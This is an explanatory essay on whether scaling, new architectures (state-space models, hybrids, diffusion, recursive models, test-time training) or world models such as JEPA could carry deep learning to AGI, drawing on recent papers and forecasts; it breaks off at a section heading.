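Deep learning systems train on far more data than people do. A writer for Transformer qualified to take a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 25 miles an hour, the real miles alone come to eight million hours, or 160,000 times as much practice as the writer had. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Sublime calculates that AlphaGo Zero played the equivalent of 44,750 years of human Go games, assuming two hours a game.

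These comparisons leave out what people learned earlier and what they inherited. The learner driver had already spent sixteen or more years seeing, moving and predicting what other people would do, and evolution had prepared the brain before that. Newborns only minutes old prefer face-like patterns to other shapes. But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. It more likely provided a good learning procedure and useful biases. This supports the critics, since it suggests that a much more efficient way to learn exists. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Transformer that people may not be better learners in general, only better at what matters in the human world. A brain would have no special advantage in predicting how proteins fold, for example.

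Training a model takes vastly more data than a childhood provides, but it only has to be done once. After that, the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned most levels in fewer actions than the typical person did.

The gap in data efficiency therefore matters most for tasks with little existing data, such as manual work, following a particular company's practices, or research in a new field of science. If AGI has to master those tasks quickly, data efficiency is a serious limit. If the definition of AGI covers only common mental work, developers may be able to buy or generate enough data, and inefficiency would only make AGI more expensive.

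### Incoherent models of the world

To plan, a system needs some internal representation of how things fit together, so that it can predict what an action would lead to. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, and it isn't obvious that this also produces an accurate representation. Two experiments central to the argument appear at first to have opposite results.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on about 20 million games of the board game Othello. Each game was a sequence of random legal moves, written as a list of squares. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about one in 10,000.

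To check whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 98% of the time, compared with about 74% for a probe on an untrained model, so most of the information came from what the model had learned. Most importantly, when the researchers altered the internal activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The model was evidently using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

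In the other experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. But they often treated two routes to the same junction differently even when the destination was the same, which a model with a coherent map should not do, because the same choices are open from there. When the researchers drew the map implied by the models' directions, it had streets that do not exist and others that crossed over their neighbours at impossible angles. Detours on about 1% of turns cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

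The difference between the two results seems to come largely from the training data. Li's model learned from random games, which reach all sorts of odd positions. The New York model that handled detours badly had learned from the shortest routes, which include no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues also trained a version on random drives, and it handled detours much better. They found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games had a more coherent picture of the game than one trained on championship play.

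This is encouraging for deep learning, because the same architecture and learning procedure gave better or worse pictures depending on what the model had seen. It is less encouraging for training on text alone, because most writing leaves out the author's mistakes and so resembles the shortest routes more than the random drives. Reinforcement learning should help, because a model that acts has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, but neither experiment tested this.

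Both studies used small models trained on only one task. The most relevant recent observation comes from ARC Prize, which reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. A system can plan with a written set of rules, though that is not the same as having a coherent internal picture. Nobody has published a check of a frontier model's internal picture of anything as complicated as a city.

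### Forming new concepts

Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis they credit to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models can recombine these concepts but, according to the hypothesis, cannot discover new basic ones. Lerchner argues that discovering them requires an agent that has its own experience and can connect symbols to physical reality.

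They imagine training a modern model on just as many tokens, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

The example asks too much, because no person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. It took humanity more than 250 years, with many thousands of people and a great many instruments. A fairer test would be a single step, such as whether a model given only the knowledge and observations of Newton's predecessors could arrive at universal gravitation. Failing that test would be real evidence for the barrier.

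The claim has been challenged most in mathematics, because new ideas there need no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results from AI systems, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices. A critic can answer that people had already posed these problems and defined the terms used to solve them. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that an OpenAI paper from late 2026 may go further and build new theory, but that this is in doubt because of a dispute over which earlier work the paper should have cited.

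Such disputes are hard to avoid, because showing that an idea is new requires knowing what was in the training data, and outsiders don't know that. Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs combines language models with symbolic methods, told Transformer that an LLM is like a dense net that always has some small holes, however finely you weave it. His company's example of a truly new idea was a strong, light sheet structured like a butterfly's wing. Transformer asked an ordinary chatbot for the same thing and got something similar, perhaps because scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

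Even if the barrier exists, it may not affect when AGI arrives. Genewein and colleagues describe it as an obstacle between AGI and superintelligence that could hold individual systems at about the human level. Very few people ever come up with a new scientific concept, so a system could match a typical adult without doing so. The barrier would matter for a definition of AGI that required the abilities of the best scientists, and for forecasts that rely on AI to invent its own successor.

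### Text, power and money

A method can also stall because it runs out of a resource it needs, and the best-known example is text. Genewein and colleagues note that models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and cite an estimate that the supply could run out this decade. Video will last longer, but people can't produce it fast enough to keep up either.

Developers could train models on text written by other models. Done naively, this makes each generation worse. But a model that spends extra computation on a problem, by trying many answers and keeping those that pass a check, can produce better work than it usually does, and developers can train the next model on that work. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way without any human games. Simulations and RL tasks also supply new data for as long as there is computation to run them. Developers can therefore use more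 computing power to make up for a shortage of text, at least where a reliable check exists, as it does in mathematics and programming but not for good judgement in business or politics.

Computing power costs money, and investment in AI hardware grows almost a hundredfold every five years at Genewein and colleagues' rate of 2.5 times a year. At that rate, an industry that spent $500 billion this year would spend about $49 trillion five years from now, or around two-fifths of today's world output. Unless AI makes the economy grow far faster, investment growth has to slow well before then.

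Electricity leads to a similar conclusion. Investment and better chips together increase the stock of computing power almost fourfold a year. If, purely for illustration, the energy needed for each calculation fell by a third every year, total power use would still multiply by about 2.5 each year. After five years, a hundred-gigawatt data centre would have replaced a one-gigawatt one, and it would use about a fifth of the electricity the United States now consumes.

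These sums show that current rates of growth can't last, but not that progress will stop when they end. Efficiency has also improved a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that people overestimate how much computation his company's models need. He says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, many of them far fewer.

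A shortage of inputs such as data or energy would favour any method that achieved more with less. That could be a new paradigm, but it could equally be a better-tuned transformer, which would be cheaper to develop and would run on the chips companies already own. A new paradigm would have its best chance if it saved so much data or energy that no series of small improvements to existing methods could match it.

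### Has scaling stopped working?

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks another age of research has begun, this time with very large computers. He argued that scaling had appealed to companies because it was a safe way to spend money, since everyone knew that more data and computation would give a better model. But the data for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

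Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but who will probably have a less impressive career than a talented student who did well after 100 hours. Sutskever now runs a company that depends on a better method existing, though he was also one of the people who did most to prove that scaling worked.

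A year later, OpenAI published figures that bear directly on his argument. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models on text they had not seen. The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and use a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that OpenAI saw major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.8 means 45%.

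Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed five years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.8 at the earlier rate, but would need less than nine months at the later one.

Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and for 2026 that seems right. The earlier part of the graph supports Sutskever more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. When Sutskever gave his interview, scaling pretraining at OpenAI, his old company, had produced little for some time.

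The sudden improvement has several possible explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of research all at once. If so, the fast rate reflects catching up and won't last. Mowshowitz also mentions that the scores may be affected by a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the sample of code is small. He doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

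*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's own pretraining loss has also fallen over time, which makes it less likely that the general decline is an artefact. This doesn't confirm the sevenfold acceleration, for which the only evidence so far comes from one company's models and one set of code.

OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. That is fairly close to what Sutskever predicted, since larger computers seem to have helped again once researchers had found better ways to use them. It does not resolve his doubts about generalisation, because a lower loss on held-out code does not show that a model can learn a new job as a person would.

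### Scaling is not the same thing as deep learning

"Scaling alone is insufficient" can mean that bigger pretraining runs won't produce AGI without changes to the rest of the recipe. There is little disagreement left about this. The strongest evidence comes from models that are more capable than others with similar or lower pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal measure of ability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

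Reinforcement learning (RL) separates o1 and o3 from the other two. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds the same effect in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale RL, at different times.

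Those gains required a new stage of training, so they count against the idea that scaling pretraining is enough. They are still a success for deep learning, which has absorbed RL. Anyone who concluded from the flat loss of 2023 to 2025 that deep learning was finished would have missed most of the progress of those years.

Some objections identify problems that scaling wouldn't fix, but they apply to language models rather than to deep learning in general. Genewein and colleagues mention a problem with learning to act from records of what other people did. Suppose a model learns from the notes of doctors who had seen a test result that the notes leave out. It learns that they prescribed a certain drug about half the time. When the model is used, it may prescribe the drug roughly at random and then treat its own prescription as a sign that the test was positive. More records of the same kind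 wouldn't correct this, but a model that acted and saw the consequences could learn to avoid this mistake, and it could do so by gradient descent.

The claim that deep learning is insufficient needs evidence of a failure that persists across architectures, training data and training goals. Incoherent world models don't qualify, since changing the training data removed much of the problem. Failure on new puzzles looked like a candidate in March 2026 but much less so by September. Catastrophic forgetting and the need for huge amounts of data are better candidates, because both relate to how gradient descent changes a network's weights. The human brain also shows that a physical system can largely avoid them. Gradient-trained systems may still be able to work around both with saved notes and enough computation, and would then reach AGI with the weaknesses still in place.

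Few well-known critics object to deep learning as a whole. Marcus and Sublime do, but LeCun objects only to language models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. His estimate does not distinguish between ideas that would improve current methods, such as a better memory for transformers, and ideas that would displace them, such as a replacement for gradient descent.

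## Could a new architecture or continual learning replace the transformer?

A transformer keeps a record of every token in its input and searches the whole record each time it generates a new one. This makes it good at retrieving details, but long texts require a lot of computation. Most proposed replacements try to reduce the computation without losing the details. Others change how a network arrives at its answer, or let it keep learning while people use it.

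### Why attention gets expensive

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those shares. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so a passage of n tokens needs

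1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

comparisons, or about half of n². A passage of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons. Doubling it to 2,000 tokens takes about 2 million, four times as many, and 100,000 tokens take 5 billion.

The rest of a layer's arithmetic grows only in proportion to the text's length, so attention accounts for a small share of the total in short texts. In a standard design with 4,096 numbers per token, attention doesn't take as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer until the text reaches about 50,000 tokens.

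Memory can run out sooner. The model stores the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with every token. Dubach estimates in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the cache takes up roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model with a million tokens of input.

Dubach also cites a proof that computing attention requires quadratic time unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about computation, is false. That condition may matter more now, since Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a weaker hypothesis that the conjecture implies. If one of them is correct, the conjecture is false and the proof no longer applies, though nobody would yet have a faster way to compute attention.

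### State-space models

A state-space model replaces the growing record with a summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it once per token:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, and y_t is the output. A sets how much of the old state is kept, B sets how the new input changes the state, and C sets how the state produces the output. In real models the state is a long list of numbers, but this example uses just one. If A is 0.9 and B and C are 1, an input of 10 followed by zeros gives outputs of 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, falling to about 0.05 after fifty steps.

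Each update takes the same amount of computation however much text came before, so doubling the text doubles the total computation. A passage of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 updates instead of 5 billion comparisons, though an update involves more arithmetic than a comparison.

The recurrent networks that transformers replaced also had a fixed-size memory, but they were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. State-space models avoid the wait because their update is linear. Substituting the first step into the second gives

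h_2 = A(A h_0 + B x_1) + B x_2 = A² h_0 + (A B x_1 + B x_2)

which has the same form as a single step. A GPU can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, all at the same time, then merge the results, and get through 1,024 steps in ten rounds. An LSTM passes its state through a curved function at every step, which rules out this shortcut.

With fixed A and B, the model treats every token the same way. *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, from Albert Gu's Goomba Lab, explains that this works well for audio, but that language needs a model that can store information selectively. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes new values of A, B and C from each token. For a filler word, it can set A near 1 and B near 0, which leaves the state almost unchanged. For a new character's name, it can raise B, and at a change of subject it can lower A to clear the state. The merging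 shortcut still works because these values depend on the input and not on the previous state.

Goomba Lab says that none of Mamba's main ingredients was new. Earlier models had large states, LSTMs had gates that controlled what to remember, and others had used the merging shortcut. Mamba's contribution was to combine them, and it came close to matching transformers on language.

### What a fixed-size state loses

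Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) found in *Repeat After Me* that transformers copy text better than state-space models, because a state-space model can't reproduce a text as long as a phone book after reading it once.

The limit is easiest to see in Gated DeltaNet, a newer relative of Mamba whose state is a table of numbers, S. The layer stores a pair by adjusting S so that multiplying it by a key k gives the matching value v. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, uses keys of 96 numbers, so each table can return exact, freely chosen values for at most 96 keys. Further pairs interfere with those already stored. A layer has 30 such tables, so it can store a lot, but its capacity is fixed, whereas an attention cache grows with the text. In return, one layer's tables take up about 1 megabyte however long the text is, while a full attention layer in a model of the same shape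 needs 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

Transformers have the opposite weakness. They are bad at tracking a situation through many changes, such as following a coin under one of several cups as they are shuffled. Every shuffle depends on the last, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it answers. A recurrent layer updates its state at every token. Merrill and colleagues' version multiplies the state S by I − 2βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged and β lies between 0 and 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β close to 1, this almost exactly swaps two entries, like swapping two cups. Without the factor of 2, it could only average them.

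Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions by training small models on snippets of code. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as it had to track more updates, and the recurrent model's fell as it had to remember a longer list. A third task required both skills, because the model had to follow a series of changes to know which item to look up. Both models got worse as this task got harder. A hybrid with both types of layer stayed almost perfect on all three tasks.

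### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

Most developers who use recurrent layers now mix them with attention. Goomba Lab says that dozens of groups have independently found that these hybrids work best with three to ten recurrent layers for each attention layer, and that major companies have scaled them up to 560 billion weights.

The most careful comparison with a transformer comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models' data and code. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (March 2026) describes a model with 7 billion weights that closely follows Ai2's earlier transformer, Olmo 3, except that three-quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text after 35% fewer.

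By the end of training, the difference in ability was modest. After the second stage of training, the hybrid scored 61.2 to the transformer's 59.8 in mathematics, 32.9 to 32.1 in code, and 70.9 to 67.3 on science questions. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the two models were adapted to long texts by different methods. When both used the same method, the gain was 6 points, and at 4,000 tokens the hybrid was 3 points behind. Olmo 3 is also a weaker baseline on long inputs than a full transformer would be, because three-quarters of its layers attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens.

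Merrill and colleagues also tested other published models. The last two columns give average scores in mathematics and code before any training to follow instructions.

| Model | Design | Weights | Training tokens | Computation (10²³ operations) | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Transformer | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.6 | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Hybrid, 25% attention layers | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.6 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
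| Falcon Mamba | Recurrent only | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 | 33.7 | 14.6 |
| Nemotron-H | Hybrid, 8% attention layers | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Falcon H1 | Hybrid, both types in every layer | 7 billion | 12 trillion | 5.5 | 65.7 | 45.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid, 15% attention layers | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 25 trillion | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Kimi Linear | Hybrid, 25% attention layers | 48 billion, 3 billion active | 6 trillion | 1.0 | 68.5 | 30.3 |
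| Qwen3 | Transformer | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 17.3 | 67.2 | 46.2 |

Only the two Olmo models had nearly the same training, so the other rows reflect differences in data as much as in architecture. Some of the averages are also suspect. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 86.3 on school arithmetic problems but 4.6 on a harder set, where much weaker models did better. Kimi Linear scored 72.4 on a Python test but 1.1 on a multi-language version of it. The low scores look more like formatting or marking errors than real gaps in ability. Even so, Falcon H1 nearly equals Qwen3 with about a third of the computation, so hybrids can compete with transformers at this size. The purely recurrent Falcon Mamba is far behind.

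Ai2 found in a token-by-token analysis that the hybrid's advantage was largest on words that carry meaning and on words that depend on keeping track of what is happening in the text, such as who a pronoun refers to. The advantage almost vanished on phrases repeated word for word from earlier in the input, which attention can look up.

How much would the hybrid's advantage matter at larger scales? Merrill and colleagues trained matched models with 60 million to 1 billion weights and fitted the scaling law

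loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and the A and B here have nothing to do with those of the state-space equations. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The difference looks small, but to lower the last term to the same level the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens. Their projections from a more flexible fit range from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion.

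By Genewein and colleagues' figures, algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, so a 1.8-fold saving equals about six months of ordinary progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much larger, an estimated 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. The hybrid's saving is also uncertain. For a training run of 10²² operations, Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's loss would be 0.042 lower, but their 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

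### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats until no blanks remain. To train it, developers hide a random share of the tokens in real text, and the model learns to restore them.

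A model that fills in several tokens per pass can generate text much faster. It can also use later words in a passage to choose earlier ones. But it chooses the tokens within each pass independently of each other, so if "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both fit, it may write "New Angeles". Avoiding such mistakes takes more passes, which use up some of the time saved.

LLaDA, a diffusion model that researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group built in 2025, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, against 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, which was trained on about 15 trillion. Inception Labs, which sells diffusion models, reported the same year that its smallest coding model produced more than 1,000 tokens a second on a single GPU. These results make diffusion a credible way to generate text, but not a replacement for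 the transformer, because the network LLaDA uses to fill in the blanks is itself a transformer, with attention in both directions in every layer.

### Small networks that reason by repetition

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal published in October 2025, has only 7 million weights, a thousandth as many as Olmo Hybrid. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad of numbers in memory. In each cycle, a two-layer network revises the scratchpad six times and then revises the answer. Three cycles make a round, and the model can run up to sixteen rounds. Counting repetitions, the puzzle can pass through 672 layers, though the model stores the weights of only two. Repeating layers is another way to avoid the transformer's fixed number of steps. Reasoning models do something similar by writing out their intermediate steps as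 text.

TRM solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, two earlier sets of coloured-grid puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had scored 37% and 4.9%. But a system built around xAI's Grok 4 had already reached about 80% and 29%, so TRM was notable for its efficiency rather than its score.

The comparison also favors TRM because its training included many altered copies of the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, whereas a language model first sees those examples when it takes the test. TRM can only solve the type of puzzle it trained on. Its results are good evidence that repetition can substitute for size on well-defined problems with one right answer. They don't show whether the same is true of open-ended work, where much of a large model's size goes into storing knowledge.

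### Learning during use

None of these designs would let a model keep what it learns on the job. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which can occur even in a network with two weights. Say the network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It then has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The new output is right, but the old input now gives 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, and training on both examples together would find them.

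Keeping new information in the context window avoids this because the weights don't change. But an assistant that handled 50,000 tokens a working day would fill a million-token window in four weeks. After that, the software has to condense the record, which loses detail. Goomba Lab points out that a transformer with a condensed history begins to resemble a state-space model.

Test-time training instead changes some of the network's weights while it reads. Gated DeltaNet already comes close. Suppose the table S should return the value v for the key k, and measure its error as ½‖Sk − v‖². A gradient step of size β changes S to

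S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

which is the update rule of the original DeltaNet. The "state" of such a layer is a small set of weights that learns by gradient descent as the text goes by. Goomba Lab notes that researchers have recently described many recurrent models in this way.

The next step is to replace the table with a more powerful learner. In 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues used a small model as the state and updated it by gradient descent on the text being processed. The small model was a two-layer neural network in some versions, and they tested the method in language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, uses a deeper memory network. The memory changes more when the input is surprising, meaning that the memory's error has a large gradient, and old content gradually fades. The largest Titans model had about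 760 million weights, and the team tested the design on inputs of more than 2 million tokens.

Both designs return to the same starting weights for each new input, so these memories are lost when the text ends unless somebody saves them. Google's Nested Learning (2025) addresses this problem more directly. It treats a network as a set of learners that update at different speeds. Some parts change every few tokens, and others change so rarely that they can hold knowledge for a long time. This is meant to let the slower parts take in new information without overwriting everything there. Google's test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion weights and did somewhat better than transformers and Titans of similar size.

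A model of that size is less than a fifth as large as Olmo Hybrid, and good results on long documents don't show that a model can learn a job over several months. A serious test would have a large model work for many weeks, then measure what it had learned and forgotten. It would also have to check that users couldn't teach the model something harmful, which is much less of a worry with frozen weights.

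### The Frankle and Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the bet, quotes the full proposition.

When Potts (2022) suggested in *Podcast episode* that Rush was going to win the bet, Rush said he expected to lose. He had made the bet partly out of optimism about science, after one of Gu's early state-space models did well on several tasks. But he thought that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead and so avoid major changes, even if a better architecture exists.

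With about three months left, Rush's prediction looks sound. Manifold traders gave Frankle's side a 56% chance in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In autumn 2025, 19 forecasters put the chance at 98% on a similar Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

The gap between 64% and 98% probably has more to do with wording than with technology. Nobody has defined "Transformer-like" precisely enough to settle whether it includes a model with attention in only a quarter of its layers. According to a Manifold commenter who asked him, Rush counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, as transformers if their parts are transformers. Rush was less sure about diffusion. Potts asked whether any model with the transformer's form of attention would lose Rush the bet, and Rush said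 he and Frankle would have to work it out. Leading companies also publish little about how they build their best models, so outsiders may not know what they are judging. Frankle should win if hybrids count as transformer-like. Rush's best chance is for a hybrid to top the rankings and for the term to be read strictly enough to exclude it.

### Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI

The publication *Transformer* presents OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, as a sign that the architecture's position is less secure. The hire itself is well established, since *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Shazeer's announcement in June and a welcome from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead the company's research on AI architecture, according to *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for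 ChatGPT creator* (Hindustan Times).

That job description covers improvements to the transformer as well as replacements for it. Moyo credits Shazeer with a key role in developing mixture of experts, which made transformers cheaper to run while keeping attention. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* reports that Google brought him back in 2024, in a $2.7 billion deal, specifically to improve its reasoning models. His move is good evidence that OpenAI thinks architecture still matters, but weak evidence that it expects to abandon the transformer.

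### Do all these models share a bottleneck?

Nine years after the transformer appeared, its rivals tend to match it without clearly beating it. Goomba Lab says that most recurrent models perform about equally well, and that a state-space model and a transformer reach roughly the same loss on ordinary text. Since such different designs get such similar results, something they share may be limiting them, and the obvious candidates are the training data and the goal of predicting the next token.

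Merrill and colleagues offer a theory that would explain this. It treats language as a long list of small tasks, from common ones such as closing a quotation to very rare ones. A model learns a task once it has seen enough examples. A better architecture may need fewer examples of each task, but the rate at which loss falls as data grows depends on how quickly tasks become rarer down the list, which is a property of the text. Architectures should therefore differ in their constants, like the B of 83.7 against 94.9, but share the same exponents. The measured exponents were statistically indistinguishable, which is consistent with the theory, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out real differences. Merrill and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the theory's exact predictions.

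The best evidence on the other side is the LSTM. The transformer's advantage over it grew with scale, at least in small experiments, so a change of architecture can sometimes improve the exponent too. Results also depend on the type of data. When Goomba Lab trained models on raw characters instead of tokens, Mamba beat a transformer trained on the same data with twice the computation. Gu has an interest in that result, but he says his team tuned the transformer for the comparison.

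Uneven tuning could also hide a real advantage. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, hybrids built with Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, did worse than plain transformers at every size. Yet Nemotron-H, which the chipmaker Nvidia built mostly from Mamba-2 layers, performs respectably. One of the two set-ups was probably a poor fit for Mamba-2.

Models that learn from the same tokenised text seem likely to share a bottleneck, so a new architecture will probably make them more efficient rather than much more capable. One trader on Manifold sold a position against the transformer for a related reason. The trader expected researchers to stop searching for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

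The methods in this section would at most replace the transformer, not deep learning. State-space models, hybrids, diffusion models and TRM are all neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and test-time training continues gradient descent during use. They also run on the chips that companies already own. Forecasts that extrapolate algorithmic efficiency already allow for changes of this size, since Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Continual learning could have a larger effect on when AGI arrives, because it would add an ability that current models lack and that some definitions of AGI require.

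## Could world models or learning from experience replace language models?

If the limits of language models come from their training data and the goal of predicting the next token, a new architecture won't help much, but a new kind of training might. Yann LeCun wants to train systems mostly on video and have them predict an abstract description of what happens next. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Each has left a large company and raised about a billion dollars to pursue his approach.

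### Why video is harder to predict than text

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Suppose a falling ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, and a model has to predict a single frame with the smallest expected squared error. Each pixel where the ball might appear is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best guess is 0.5. The model therefore predicts two faint balls, one on each side, which is an impossible outcome.

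Modern video generators avoid this by producing one plausible future at a time, but they still have to fill in every pixel. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a generator has to place each blade of grass. Placing each blade does little to help a robot cross the field.

### How JEPA works

LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. An embedding, or representation, is the list of numbers a network turns its input into. A JEPA predicts these representations rather than the pixels or words themselves.

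V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta built for video, works as follows. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into representations. A second network, the predictor, receives these along with the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the representations of the hidden blocks. Meanwhile, a second encoder processes the whole clip, including the hidden parts, and produces the representations that the predictor should have given. The loss is the difference between the two:

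loss = | predictor(encoder(visible blocks), hidden positions) − second encoder(whole clip) |

If the second encoder gives (0.2, 0.9) for a hidden block and the predictor gives (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor. Because training also shapes the representations, they can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving ball.

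### How a representation collapses

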